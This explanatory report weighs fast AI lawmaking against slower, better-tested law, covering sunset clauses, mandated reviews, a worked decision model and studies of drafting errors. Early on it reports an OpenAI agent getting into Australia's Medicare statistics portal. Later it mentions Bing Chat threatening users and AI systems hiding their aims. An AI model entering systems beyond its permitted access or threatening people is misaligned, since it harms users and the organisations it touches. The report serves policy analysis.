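# Legislative speed and quality in AI regulation: how hurried laws, sunset clauses and mandated reviews perform

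## What a legislature gives up when it acts quickly

A bill usually spends months or years in consultation, analysis, drafting and several rounds of parliamentary debate before it takes effect. An expedited law is one that a legislature adopts by a shortened procedure, or in far less time than these stages usually take. Lawmakers have reason to hurry when regulating artificial intelligence (AI), since the technology changes while they deliberate, but they often know little about the systems they would be regulating, which is a reason to take longer.

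Australia faces this choice now. In June 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI revealed the breach only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), and new AI laws may start in 2027. Ministers commissioned a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Under one, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government would consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia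 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Turning that recommendation into law requires deciding what counts as misaligned behaviour (roughly, an AI system pursuing something its operators did not want), how soon a company must report it, who receives the report and what the penalty is for failing to report. The government has not released the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check whether a definition based on this breach would cover the next one. A year of consultation would probably produce a better definition, but it would also delay the new duty by a year. In the Medicare case, the government heard nothing for about three months.

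British parliamentarians face the same dilemma. Alex Sobel, chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for a comprehensive AI law in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), but concedes there that AI moves so fast that "its impact is hard to accurately predict".

### What each stage can catch

In the United Kingdom, for example, work on a law starts well before Parliament sees a bill. Under the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), the government's published instructions to officials, a department usually issues a discussion document (a green paper), then detailed proposals (a white paper), and holds one or more rounds of public consultation. Consultation catches factual mistakes. Officials may believe that a company can detect a certain kind of AI failure within a day, and an engineer who runs such systems can tell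 them that it takes a week. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, likewise says that consultation lets governments test their assumptions and find alternatives. Its members consult only moderately well. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average score for consulting on primary laws (those the legislature itself must approve) rose from 2.0 in 2014 to 2.26 in 2024.

Officials also write an impact assessment, an analysis of a proposed law's expected costs, benefits and alternatives. UK departments generally have to write one for any regulation that affects businesses, civil society or public services. It can show that a rule's costs exceed its benefits, or that a cheaper measure could replace it. It shows less when nobody has data, as is common with a new technology.

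The Parliamentary Counsel, the specialist government lawyers who write bills, cannot start until ministers have agreed the policy, and they exchange drafts with the department until both are satisfied. Drafting exposes ambiguities, clashes with existing statutes and possible breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights, on which a minister must sign a statement. An ambiguity that drafting misses can end up in court. Under *Pepper v Hart*, judges may then consult what the minister told Parliament, but only if the statute is unclear or leads to an absurdity and the minister's words are clear. The Cabinet Office warns officials that a correction to such a statement will probably come too late if the House has already passed the bill.

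In Parliament the bill goes through five stages in each chamber. First reading is a formality. At second reading members debate the principle and can reject a bill if they disagree with its aim. Most defects in the text ought to surface at committee stage, when a small group of members usually hears from experts and interest groups, then examines the bill clause by clause and considers amendments. A witness might point out, for example, that the bill's definition of an AI system also covers spreadsheets. At report stage the full chamber can amend the bill again, which allows it to correct mistakes in the committee's amendments. At third reading the chamber makes its final decision on the whole bill.

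The House of Lords, the second chamber, then repeats the sequence. Officials should update the impact assessment and explanatory notes to cover the House of Commons' changes, and a Lords committee examines the powers the bill would give ministers. A late Commons amendment may get its only careful reading in the Lords.

### How governments shorten the stages

By convention the UK leaves minimum gaps between stages. These are the usual ones in the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, an explainer from a London think tank:

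| Gap | House of Commons | House of Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Publication or first reading to second reading | Two weeks | Two weekends |
| Second reading to committee | One week or ten days | 14 days |
| Committee to report | One week | 14 days |
| Report to third reading | None | Three sitting days |

Together the gaps between a bill's stages come to nine or ten weeks, not counting weeks when Parliament is in recess. Much of the useful reading happens in this time, as lawyers and companies study the text, members hear from them, and somebody drafts an amendment. The Cabinet Office tells officials not to expect the minimum gaps. But PoliticsHome, a Westminster news site, put the median first gap for government bills in the last parliament at 14 days, which is shorter than that advice suggests.

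A fast-tracked bill in the UK still passes through every stage, but the government shortens the time spent on them. In the Commons, it controls the timetable and can ask its majority to cap the debate. It has no built-in majority in the Lords, where peers must agree to suspend the rule against taking a bill through more than two stages in one day. Ministers can also introduce the same bill in both chambers at once, which lets the Lords hold its opening debate early and saves up to a month. In an extreme case, Parliament took the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020, which put the post-Brexit agreement with the EU into British law, through all its stages in a single day.

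When a bill goes through every stage in one day, several of those stages can achieve very little. Nobody outside the legislature has time to study the bill between the debate on its principle and the vote on its clauses. Emergency bills also usually go to a committee of the whole House instead of a small one, so there is no session with expert witnesses. The Institute for Government expects this to make legal errors and unintended consequences more likely, which is a reasonable inference from how the process works but not a measurement.

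Some haste is harmless, such as when governments fast-track bills to correct a mistake in an earlier law or because a court ruling has stopped a law from working as intended. Other fast-tracked bills respond to a real emergency, as the Coronavirus Act 2020 did. Some seem to serve mainly to show that ministers are doing something. The House of Lords Constitution Committee has put the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which followed a series of attacks on children, in that group.

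A legislature may also have to cut parts of a bill to pass it quickly. Before a general election, governments need the opposition's cooperation to finish outstanding bills in a few days, and they usually get it by dropping contentious clauses. In 2017 the government dropped more than half the clauses of a finance bill this way. In 2024 eight bills became law within two sitting days, and the government abandoned ten others.

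A bill can also be rushed before it reaches parliament. Kim Leadbeater, the MP who introduced the bill to legalise assisted dying, had 85 days to work out the policy and instruct a drafter before the first debate, although PoliticsHome estimated that Parliament might go on to spend up to 200 hours on it. Mackie, Musa and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quality of Legislative Process*, a report for the European Commission, that members of parliament in some EU countries can propose laws with no prior impact assessment or structured consultation. Governments can exploit this, as Hungary's did when it used members of the governing party to avoid its duty to consult, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Deficiencies of the Law-Making Process in Hungary*. A law proposed this way may spend weeks in parliament and still have skipped the stages that test its premises.

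### Quality, durability and their measures

Legislative quality is the degree to which a law is free of drafting errors, rests on analysis, survives in court and achieves its stated aim. Durability is how long a law stays in force without repeal or major amendment. A law can last without being good, and even a good one may need frequent adjustment if its subject keeps changing.

The easiest way to assess the quality of legislation is to look at procedure. SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the EU, has an indicator called *Use of extraordinary proceedings for the adoption of government-sponsored draft laws*. A country earns five points if its parliament passes fewer than 2% of government-sponsored laws by urgent or shortened procedure in a year, and none if the share exceeds 18%. Mackie and colleagues propose 28 indicators under five principles (integrity, transparency, inclusiveness,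 robustness and rigour, predictability and regularity), favouring ones that researchers can collect easily. Such indicators can show whether a parliament had the chance to catch errors in a law, but not whether the law contained any. SIGMA's ratio also covers only government-sponsored laws, so a government could improve its score by handing its urgent bills to friendly members of parliament.

Experts can instead judge the laws themselves. A contribution to PSA Parliaments, the website of a British network of parliamentary scholars, uses the term "legislative basket case" for a law with flaws across a wide range of indicators. Such laws miss their goals, conflict with other statutes, go through parliament in a rush and need frequent amendment. This is a convincing description of a bad law, but it can't be used to test whether haste makes laws bad, because haste is part of the definition.

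Court rulings are firmer evidence, but judges review only the laws that somebody challenges, and in some countries they cannot strike down a statute. Evaluating whether a law achieved its aim comes closest to testing what most people mean by a good law, but it is slow and requires an estimate of what would have happened without the law.

Durability is easier to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. Researchers can record the years until repeal, the number of times a parliament amends a law, or the share of new laws that it amends within a fixed period. Suppose that Australia passes an AI reporting law and amends it eight months later. The amendment might repair a definition that never worked, which would be a fault in the original law. It might add a type of incident that nobody could be blamed for missing, because it had not been seen when the law passed. Or a new majority might want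 something else. The data would record each of these as one early amendment.

When nobody amends a law, it is just as hard to tell how well the law works. It may work well, or the legislature may be unable to agree on a fix or find time for one. A plan to pass a law now and fix it later depends on finding that time, which is scarce. The British cabinet committee that plans legislation usually receives about twice as many bids for bills as it has places, so a department that wants to fix last year's law competes with everyone who wants a new one.

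### What the OECD averages can support

On average, OECD member countries passed 16% of their primary laws in 2021 by expedited processes (OECD, 2025). That count covers laws that went through an extraordinary procedure or, in countries without one, passed within ten days of introduction. The OECD also counts 14 member countries with rules allowing parliament to expedite, modify or bypass the standard procedure. Legislatures amended 11% of new primary laws within a year. The OECD's summary dates this figure to 2021 too, but according to its method note, the laws date from 2020 and the count follows each of them for 365 days. Canada, Estonia, Spain and the United States amended none of theirs in that time.

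The data cannot show that the first number caused the second, since the 16% describes laws of 2021 and the 11% describes laws of 2020. The two figures also cover different countries. France and Latvia have a figure for speed but none for amendment, Sweden and Switzerland have one for amendment but none for speed, and Germany, Italy and Hungary have neither. Nor can two averages show whether the laws that parliaments hurried were the ones they amended. Even if they were, the reason might be the emergency rather than the haste. Parliaments passed pandemic laws quickly because a virus was spreading, and its continued spread gave them cause to change those laws quickly too. To isolate the effect of haste, a researcher would have to compare laws on similar subjects, in similar circumstances, that differ mainly in how fast they passed.

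An annual share of accelerated laws can hide large changes within the year. In Slovakia, the national human rights centre (SNSLP) counted 12 accelerated laws out of 115 in 2023, or 10.4%. Only two of the 105 laws passed before that autumn's change of government were accelerated, compared with all ten passed in the rest of the year. On SIGMA's scale, the first period would earn full marks and the second none. The share also depends on which laws are counted. The OECD leaves out amendments to existing statutes, which made up 96 of the 115 laws. Of the 19 new acts, three were accelerated, or about 16%.

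### If nobody acts

A legislature that moves fast can provide for later correction in the same statute through a sunset clause, a mandated review or a power to make delegated rules. In practice, these differ in what happens if no one takes further action.

A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If an Australian reporting law had a three-year sunset and parliament did nothing, companies would no longer have to report after three years, however useful the reports had been. To keep the law, its supporters would have to win a majority a second time. The House of Lords Constitution Committee has called for more sunset clauses in fast-tracked laws, partly so that Parliament can reconsider them in a calmer atmosphere. A conditional sunset makes expiry depend on a finding, such as the result of an evaluation, so its drafters need to specify what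 happens if no evaluation is produced.

A mandated review is a legal duty to evaluate or report on a law by a set date. The law continues whatever the review finds, and normally even if the minister never carries the review out, so its critics, rather than its supporters, need a new majority to change the outcome. The Lords committee also asked for more scrutiny of fast-tracked laws after they pass. The government broadly welcomed its recommendations, but no comprehensive reform followed.

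A delegated rule is a binding rule that a government or agency makes under a power granted by statute. The reporting law might leave the list of reportable incidents to a minister, who could add a new type without a new bill. If the minister doesn't update the list, it stays in force even if it is out of date. If the minister never issues a list, companies have a duty to report incidents but no rule specifies which ones. The legislature gains flexibility but gives up its say over the details, most of all under what British lawyers call Henry VIII powers, which let ministers amend an act of Parliament. The Cabinet Office therefore requires departments to publish a memorandum justifying the delegated powers in a bill.

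Legislatures can combine review duties with delegated powers, as the EU did in its AI Act, or with a sunset clause. A review due some months before a law expires would give members findings to consider before they vote on renewal.

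## When it pays to legislate now and when it pays to wait

Whether a legislature should hurry depends mainly on how likely it is to get the law wrong at first and how likely it is to fix the mistake afterwards. If Australia's parliament could rewrite a bad definition of misaligned behaviour within weeks, it would lose little by passing one now. A year or two of consultation seems worthwhile if the bad definition would probably stay in force for ten years.

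### Two dilemmas about timing

David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology, described the general dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, a government can still change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, people and companies depend on the technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the first half of the dilemma: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Governments learn about the harms late because a new technology is still changing. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, its effects become visible only once companies have built it into products that many people use.

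Collingridge's answer to this problem was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. When that cost is unknown in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a government loses less if they turn out badly. His examples of the opposite included nuclear power and the US space shuttle, whose long lead times and specialised infrastructure made any error expensive. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not saying who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would gain any influence over it.

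The same test works for statutes. A duty to report incidents is fairly easy to change later, since parliament can revise the form that companies fill in. A licensing system is harder to undo once the government has set up an agency and companies have reorganised around its rules.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by over 100 experts, calls the AI version of this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. When the report came out in February 2026, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and they have since gone well past that. Researchers who began a two-year study of the earlier agents would report on systems that newer ones had replaced.

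Collingridge worried that the technology would become hard to change. Bengio and colleagues add that laws can also become hard to change, so governments that act too early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions". Passing a law early is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice.

How long a government can safely wait depends on the harm and on how much warning it would get. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. It would still defer some risks until more is known about the capabilities behind them, partly because AI progress does not usually come in large jumps. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is less confident about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's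 control. If progress is extremely rapid and systems commonly hide their real aims, a government that waits for a clear sign may not have time left to do the technical research and build up its regulators.

### The option value of waiting

A company that can build a factory this year or next has an option, and it uses up the option by building now. If it cannot recover the money and will know more about demand next year, the option is worth something, and building now has to earn enough to make up for losing it. Parisi and colleagues applied this reasoning to lawmaking in 2004. As Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, summarise the model, it favours delay to the extent that:

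- lawmakers cannot recover what they spend on making the law
- the legal environment is becoming more certain
- the value of having the law grows over time
- the law's immediate benefits are small

AI fits this list only in part. A parliament can't recover the months it spends on a bill. But it is doubtful that the environment is becoming more certain, because new systems may raise questions as fast as research answers the old ones. The immediate benefits are also not always small, since a reporting duty could be useful from the first incident.

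Fagan and Khan study the opposite danger, that a crisis arrives before the law. In their model, the crisis comes at a random time. A law already in force reduces the damage, and reduces it more if people have prepared. People prepare more when they expect the law soon. For example, families may stay and repair their houses if the government will finish a sea wall in two years, but they have little reason to if the flood will probably come first. The best date for the law is therefore earlier than it would be if people's behaviour were fixed. A government that builds too early may still put the wall in the wrong place or make it too low. Fagan and Khan also assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same outcome, so their model does not apply easily to rules that the regulated companies oppose.

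### The case for relying on existing law

Some opponents of early AI rules would wait indefinitely. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law on fraud, contracts and liability for harm already covers most of what people fear from AI, and that judges can adapt it case by case. In Dickinson's view, changes to the law in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". Dickinson expects specific rules to go wrong because legislators can't gather the detailed, shifting information that good rules would need, and because large technology companies will help write the rules and shape them to suit themselves. Dickinson also argues that agencies find the procedures for updating rules so burdensome that they stop trying, and that the law may lock in early designs that engineers would otherwise have dropped.

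If Dickinson is right, a hurried law is likely to be flawed and unlikely to be corrected. Dickinson's argument also implies that a good new law is less valuable, because courts can still address harms while the legislature waits. The argument is strongest for harms that somebody notices and can sue over. It is weaker when nobody outside the company knows what happened, as in the months before OpenAI revealed the Medicare breach.

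Dickinson's historical examples, from the printing press to video games, are mostly of lawmakers overreacting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) instead describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation until long after it was needed. These cases show that both overreaction and delay happen, but neither set is a representative sample, so they don't show which is more common.

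### An illustrative model

A small model can show how these considerations trade off. It is illustrative, and the numbers are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a hurried law is sound | 0.6 |
| b | Monthly gain from a sound law | 10 |
| c | Monthly cost of a flawed law | 5 |
| T | Months of waiting | 24 |
| L | Months that remain after the wait | 96 |
| r | Chance that the legislature corrects a flawed law at month T | Varies |

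If the legislature acts now, it can expect to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 a month, or 96 over the first two years. If it waits, it gains nothing in that time, but then gets a law that is certain to be sound.

After month 24 the hurried law does worse only if it was flawed and nobody corrected it, which has a probability of 0.4 × (1 − r). The country then loses 15 a month compared with waiting: the 10 that a sound law would have brought, plus the 5 of damage. Over 96 months the expected loss is 96 × 0.4 × 15 × (1 − r), or 576 × (1 − r). In general:

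Acting now minus waiting = T[pb − (1 − p)c] − L(1 − p)(1 − r)(b + c)

With these numbers, acting now is better than waiting only if r is above 0.83. The threshold is high, even though the law is more likely to be sound than flawed and does good on average from its first day, because the head start lasts two years while an uncorrected mistake lasts eight. If the legislature corrected half of its flawed laws, waiting would be better by 192, which is what a sound law yields in about 19 months.

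If only 24 months remain after the wait, the bar falls to 0.33. This could happen when a technology changes so fast that even the carefully prepared law would need replacing after two years. Getting the law right at the first attempt then matters less, because a flawed law would soon be replaced anyway.

The threshold also depends on p. If p is below one in three, the hurried law does more harm than good even in its first two years, and no rate of correction makes up for that as long as waiting is sure to produce a sound law.

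Waiting may not produce a law, because the opportunity may pass or other bills may take the scarce parliamentary time. If waiting leads to a law only with probability w, its expected value falls by (1 − w)bL, which shifts the comparison in favour of acting now. At w = 0.5 and L = 96, that shift is 480. Adding the head start of 96 gives 576, which equals the largest possible loss from uncorrected mistakes, so acting now is better for any r above zero. At w = 0.8, it is better if r is above 0.5.

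The two chances, w and r, probably move together, because both depend on the same parliament finding time and a majority. If they are equal, the difference simplifies to [pb − (1 − p)c] × [T + L(1 − r)]. Acting now is then better whenever a hurried law does more good than harm on average, however often the parliament returns to the subject. So within this model, waiting is better than passing such a law only if correcting a flawed law is harder than passing a new one.

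A flawed law may well be hard to correct, because once it exists the problem looks dealt with, and whoever gains from the flaw will defend it. But a visible failure can put the subject back on the agenda. Correction rates are hard to find, because counts of amended laws do not show how many laws were flawed.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In the model, every delay or mistake amounts to a number of bad months, after which things can be put right. Suppose instead that something irreversible might happen during the two-year wait, and that only a sound law would prevent it. Since the hurried law would be sound with probability 0.6, the expected loss would have to be 320 to cancel waiting's lead of 192 when r is 0.5. That would take a 10% chance of a disaster that did as much harm as a sound law does good in 320 months, or nearly 27 years. A breach like the one at Medicare would do far less harm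 than that, but a catastrophe such as loss of control might cause would easily do more.

However, the danger has to fall mainly within the waiting period to favour legislating now. If it is just as great every month afterwards, an uncorrected flawed law leaves the country exposed for another eight years. With r at 0.5, including this constant danger strengthens the case for waiting. High stakes are therefore a good argument for haste only if the danger is near, or if even a flawed law would offer some protection.

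A legislature can also take partial action now. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot reverse the decision. The company and the regulator both learn about the technology's dangers as it scales up and as time passes. The company may bear less of the harm than society does, or capture more of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps the technology's scale in each period and revises the cap as information comes in.

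The cap is set at the level the regulator would choose, given what it knows. A company that moves more slowly than the cap allows may have learned something bad, or may want to keep the option of stopping later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that its caution leaves society no worse off in expectation. The cap is also the only such policy that a regulator has no reason to abandon later. Slowing down gives people time to develop remedies as well as to learn.

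But the result assumes a regulator that can measure the scale of a technology and move the cap promptly. A legislature that has to pass a new statute for each adjustment can't act that quickly, so a fixed cap written into law may soon be too strict for safe systems or too loose for dangerous ones.

### Laws that go out of date

In the model, a law that starts out sound stays sound. Suppose instead that the technology changes, so that a sound law written today has a 50% chance of going wrong by month 24. The legislature then needs to correct 70% of hurried laws instead of 40%, and the threshold for acting now rises from 0.83 to 0.90.

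A law passed after waiting will also become outdated. If that happens two years after it passes, its advantage lasts only 24 months, and the bar drops to 0.62. Rapid change therefore counts against a hurried law only if the later law would stay current for longer. It might, if researchers have settled on stable ways of measuring AI systems by then. Otherwise, the legislature faces the same problem two years later.

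In a theoretical comparison, Anderlini's *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth* finds that rigid law, set in advance, is better for a young technology than flexible law, set once the current technology is known. Lawmakers' inability to commit themselves does the most damage at this early stage. Companies may hold back from investing if they expect the government to change the rules after they have spent the money. The flexible system does better at intermediate stages, when the law needs to change, and the two perform equally well for mature technologies. The comparison concerns innovation and growth, so it offers little guidance on rules against catastrophic harm, and it is not obvious which stage AI has reached.

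### Learning that needs a law

The model's most generous assumption is that two years of waiting yield a sound law. A legislature learns little by waiting if companies hold the evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind them, so outsiders learned much less than they could have.

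Companies may also influence what a regulator learns. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* models an adviser with its own interests, such as a firm that wants its regulator to wait. The firm chooses what information to acquire and disclose. That information affects the regulator's beliefs, and the prospect of learning more gives the regulator a reason to keep waiting. A promised study can therefore delay a rule before the study has produced any results.

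If the law passed after the wait has only an 80% chance of being sound, and nobody corrects it later, the threshold for acting now falls from 0.83 to 0.33. If legislators learn nothing by waiting, so that the later law is no more likely to be sound than the hurried one, acting now is always better with these numbers.

Casper and colleagues conclude that governments wanting evidence-based policy should start with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that carefully tailored policy can speed up scientific understanding. This argument is persuasive for a reporting duty, since the reports would help a parliament write its next law. It is less persuasive for a ban or a licensing system, which could do a lot of damage if flawed and might prevent the uses that would have shown whether the technology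 was safe.

### Buying information with a temporary law

A legislature that wants to act and learn at the same time can pass a law that expires. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007), the fullest statement of this idea, treats a sunset clause as a way of splitting one decision into stages. By the expiry date, legislators know at least as much as they did at the start, so they are more likely to choose well if they use what they know. Venture capitalists do something similar when they fund a new company in instalments and can stop after any of them. The US Constitution limits military appropriations to two years, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to debate the need for an army again.

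Gersen expects temporary laws to help when people have just been frightened. People tend to overestimate vivid or recent dangers, and politicians find it hard to resist their demands. A sunset clause postpones the long-term commitment until the fear may have faded. Gersen illustrates this with laws that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gersen also acknowledges that people may have underestimated the danger before the shock, in which case the sudden demand for a law is a correction.

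An expiry date may also make lobbyists more honest. A company that knows more about its product than legislators do can mislead them once and benefit from a permanent law for years. If the law has to be renewed, legislators can punish the company at renewal for misleading them.

Gersen acknowledges that legislators may examine a temporary law less carefully because it is temporary, and that they may ignore what they learn from it. For example, Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers and eventually made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But renewal is not automatic. Congress let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services lapse in 1992.

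Companies may behave differently under a law they expect to expire. If it requires expensive changes, they may do the minimum and wait, and the law will look less effective than a permanent one would have been. If it offers a benefit, they may rush to use it before it expires and make the law look better than it is. Gersen therefore expects lawmakers to learn most from temporary laws when the useful information comes from sources other than companies' response to the law, such as ongoing scientific research. When an AI law expires after three years, lawmakers could use three years of new safety research to decide what comes next, even if companies made only half-hearted efforts to comply.

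When the original law was sound, a renewal vote mainly gives opponents a second chance to stop it. The illustrative model gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose that a law expires at month 24 unless the legislature renews it, and that legislators correct one flawed law in four and let the rest lapse. Compared with a permanent law, the sunset then gains 0.4 × 0.75 × 5 = 1.5 a month by ending flawed laws, but loses 6 a month multiplied by the chance that a sound law lapses. The sunset is therefore better only if legislators renew more than 75% of sound laws. That threshold is higher if they also renew some flawed ones, as Congress did with the hiring credit.

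## How haste produces errors and weak analysis

In the model above, a hurried law has a 60% chance of being sound, but nobody has measured the real figure. Researchers have counted drafting errors, tracked how soon parliaments amend their laws, and compared drugs that a regulator approved close to a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Most of this evidence suggests that haste does some damage. But the evidence is more limited than critics of rushed laws tend to assume, and two of the main studies of legislation do not measure speed.

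### How defects get into a hurried law

A short timetable first deprives a bill of outside scrutiny. The fullest account of this is the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), an inquiry prompted by a run of emergency bills. The committee listed more than 30 bills that British governments had rushed through Parliament in about 20 years, which one law professor put at under 5% of the total. The Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official, said that in extreme cases the ability of outsiders to comment is "in practice non-existent". The Law Society, which represents solicitors and normally suggests corrections to bills, said it had no scope to do so on bills rushed that fast.

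JUSTICE, a legal reform charity, told the committee that a rushed bill also harms other bills. The same few people read every bill, so an emergency bill takes them away from whatever else is before Parliament that week. Comparing fast bills with slow ones would understate the harm of haste, because the slow bills would have suffered too.

Even a few hours of outside review can change a bill. In May 2020, New Zealand's government showed its main COVID-19 bill to some academics the night before introducing it. Their comments led to several changes, including an expiry date, according to *Expediting Democratic, Civil and Political Rights* (Bentley, 2022). But the draft still let police enter marae, the meeting grounds of Māori communities, without a warrant, which caused a public outcry as soon as the bill was published.

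Haste probably harms definitions most, because they need to be tested against real cases that only practitioners know. If Australia's reporting law covered any occasion on which an AI agent "acts outside its instructions", the regulator would receive thousands of useless reports, because agents constantly do this in trivial ways, such as opening a file that nobody mentioned. A serious report could easily get lost among them.

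Haste also weakens officials' analysis. In November 2021 New Zealand's parliament took a bill on vaccine passes and compulsory vaccination through all its stages in a day. The Ministry of Justice had less time than Cabinet guidance allows to check a draft against the country's Bill of Rights. It concluded that the draft infringed eight rights. Bentley notes that the government had announced the policy five weeks earlier, so it had time for a longer process.

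Late additions to a bill get the least reading. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that officials with a fast-moving emergency bill find it "nearly irresistible" to attach one or two measures they already had in mind. Late changes can also introduce accidental errors. In 2020, Louisiana legislators passed a bill meant to discourage lawsuits over car accidents and reduce payouts. According to Claims Journal (2020), an insurance trade publication, a last-minute wording error could have required courts to award some claimants more money.

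On 30 April 2020, New Zealand's parliament passed the wrong version of a tax bill. It contained a loan scheme for small businesses that was missing from the version the parties had received beforehand. Bentley attributes this to an apparent mix-up between the drafters and the printers. Only one member remarked on the difference during the final debate. Of the 17 COVID-19 bills in Bentley's data, 12 skipped the select committee, where the public can comment and members examine the text in detail.

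These cases show how haste can cause defects. They don't show how often it does, because ordinary bills contain mistakes too.

### Counting drafting errors

When a US Senate committee corrects a published report, the new edition replaces the original and carries a small star on its title page, even if only one word has changed. Lewallen (2016), in *Legislative Error and the "Politics of Haste"*, used these "star prints", which record some of the Senate's mistakes, to study errors from 1981 to 2012. Errors were related to one party controlling both chambers, a new party taking over the majority, and committees' workload and inexperienced members.

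In a later article, *Why Congressional Republicans may come to regret moving so quickly*, Lewallen (2017) estimated that the odds of an error were about 10% higher under unified control. Errors also rose when Congress cut funding for the Senate's legislative counsel, the lawyers who help members draft bills. Congress cut that office's budget by almost 14% in 2013–14 and by another 11% in December 2015.

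Lewallen attributes the effect of unified control to haste: a party that controls everything tries to pass as much as it can before the next election, and takes less care. In an interview with VICE, Lewallen credited the phrase "politics of haste" to the political scientist David Mayhew. The explanation is plausible, but unified control is only a proxy for speed, and it also leaves the opposition with less power to delay a bill while somebody checks it. Star prints record only the mistakes that somebody caught, so a careful committee could have more of them than a careless one. Committee reports also only explain bills and are not themselves law.

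The findings on workload and funding may be more useful to a legislature in a hurry. They suggest that errors depend on how much skilled attention each bill gets. A parliament can increase that attention by hiring more drafters, even when it cannot allow more time.

*From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) examined 75,865 Italian laws from 1948 to 2016. One party led every Italian government until the end of the Cold War, when the party system collapsed and politicians could no longer count on long careers. Parliament went from producing 261,000 words of law per quarter to 475,000, and the average law grew from 3.7 pages to 12.8.

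Drafting worsened on all four measures that Gratton and colleagues took from style manuals. Sentences grew 21% longer, for example, and laws referred to other laws about twice as often. German laws showed no such break, although Germany also went through the end of the Cold War and joined the same European single market.

Gratton and colleagues argue that a politician gets credit for a reform when it passes and blame only once people can see that it has failed. If an election is likely before then, passing a bad law is a safe way to look competent. They tested this with data on individual members of parliament, using earnings outside politics as a rough measure of competence. In parliaments that ended early, low earners introduced more bills relative to high earners than in full-term parliaments, a difference of 1.33 bills per member, or a fifth of the average. Laws that began as low earners'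 bills also scored worse on a combined index of drafting quality.

These results concern politicians' time horizons, and none of the tests uses how many days parliament spent on a bill. The closest is a statistical model of what follows a burst of legislation. After a quarter in which parliament produced about 35% more words of law than usual, drafting quality fell by around 5%. The German data gave a qualitatively similar result. So producing a lot of law at once seems to worsen at least its style. This doesn't show whether the laws also worked less well, since a law written in short sentences can still fail to achieve its purpose.

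### Laws without impact assessments

Brenner and Fazekas's *Can impact assessments tame legislative drift?* (2021), a Central European University study, comes closer to testing both analysis and speed. Brenner and Fazekas tracked month by month more than 2,500 laws passed in France, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom between 2006 and 2012, until a parliament first amended them or the period ended. Laws with a published impact assessment had an amendment rate 32% to 42% lower than those without one. The estimates control for differences between the countries, and most also control for the length of the law and changes in the government's strength and ideology.

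Brenner and Fazekas also recorded how many days each bill spent in parliament. The results differ sharply by country. The last column shows their estimates converted into the effect of doubling that time.

| Country | Laws analysed | Rate of first amendment if the law had an impact assessment | Rate of first amendment if the bill spent twice as long in parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 369 | 50% lower | No clear link |
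| Hungary | 1,140 | 4.4 times as high | 59% higher |
| Italy | 454 | 72% lower | 29% lower |
| United Kingdom | 222 | No clear link | No clear link |

Laws that spent longer in parliament lasted longer in Italy, but not in Hungary. For the four countries together, doubling the time in parliament went with a rate of amendment about 7% higher, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Brenner and Fazekas suggest that a long passage may mean members deliberated carefully, or it may mean they fought over the bill, in which case the losing side will want to change it later.

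The result for impact assessments is also hard to interpret, because governments do not choose at random which bills to assess. For example, they can exempt emergency measures, which parliaments may amend early regardless of their quality. The Hungarian figure is based on only 31 assessed laws. Brenner and Fazekas also count thorough and perfunctory assessments alike.

The link was strongest after a change in the governing party, which raised the rate of amendment by about 30% for laws without an assessment but not for laws with one. Assessed laws may have been better, or an assessment may equally make a law look technical and impartial, and so harder for a new government to attack. Brenner and Fazekas take the second possibility seriously. It would mean that assessments make laws more durable without improving their quality.

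### Rushed regulations

Two American studies of regulations, a kind of delegated rule, do measure time. Advocacy institutes that generally favour less regulation published both.

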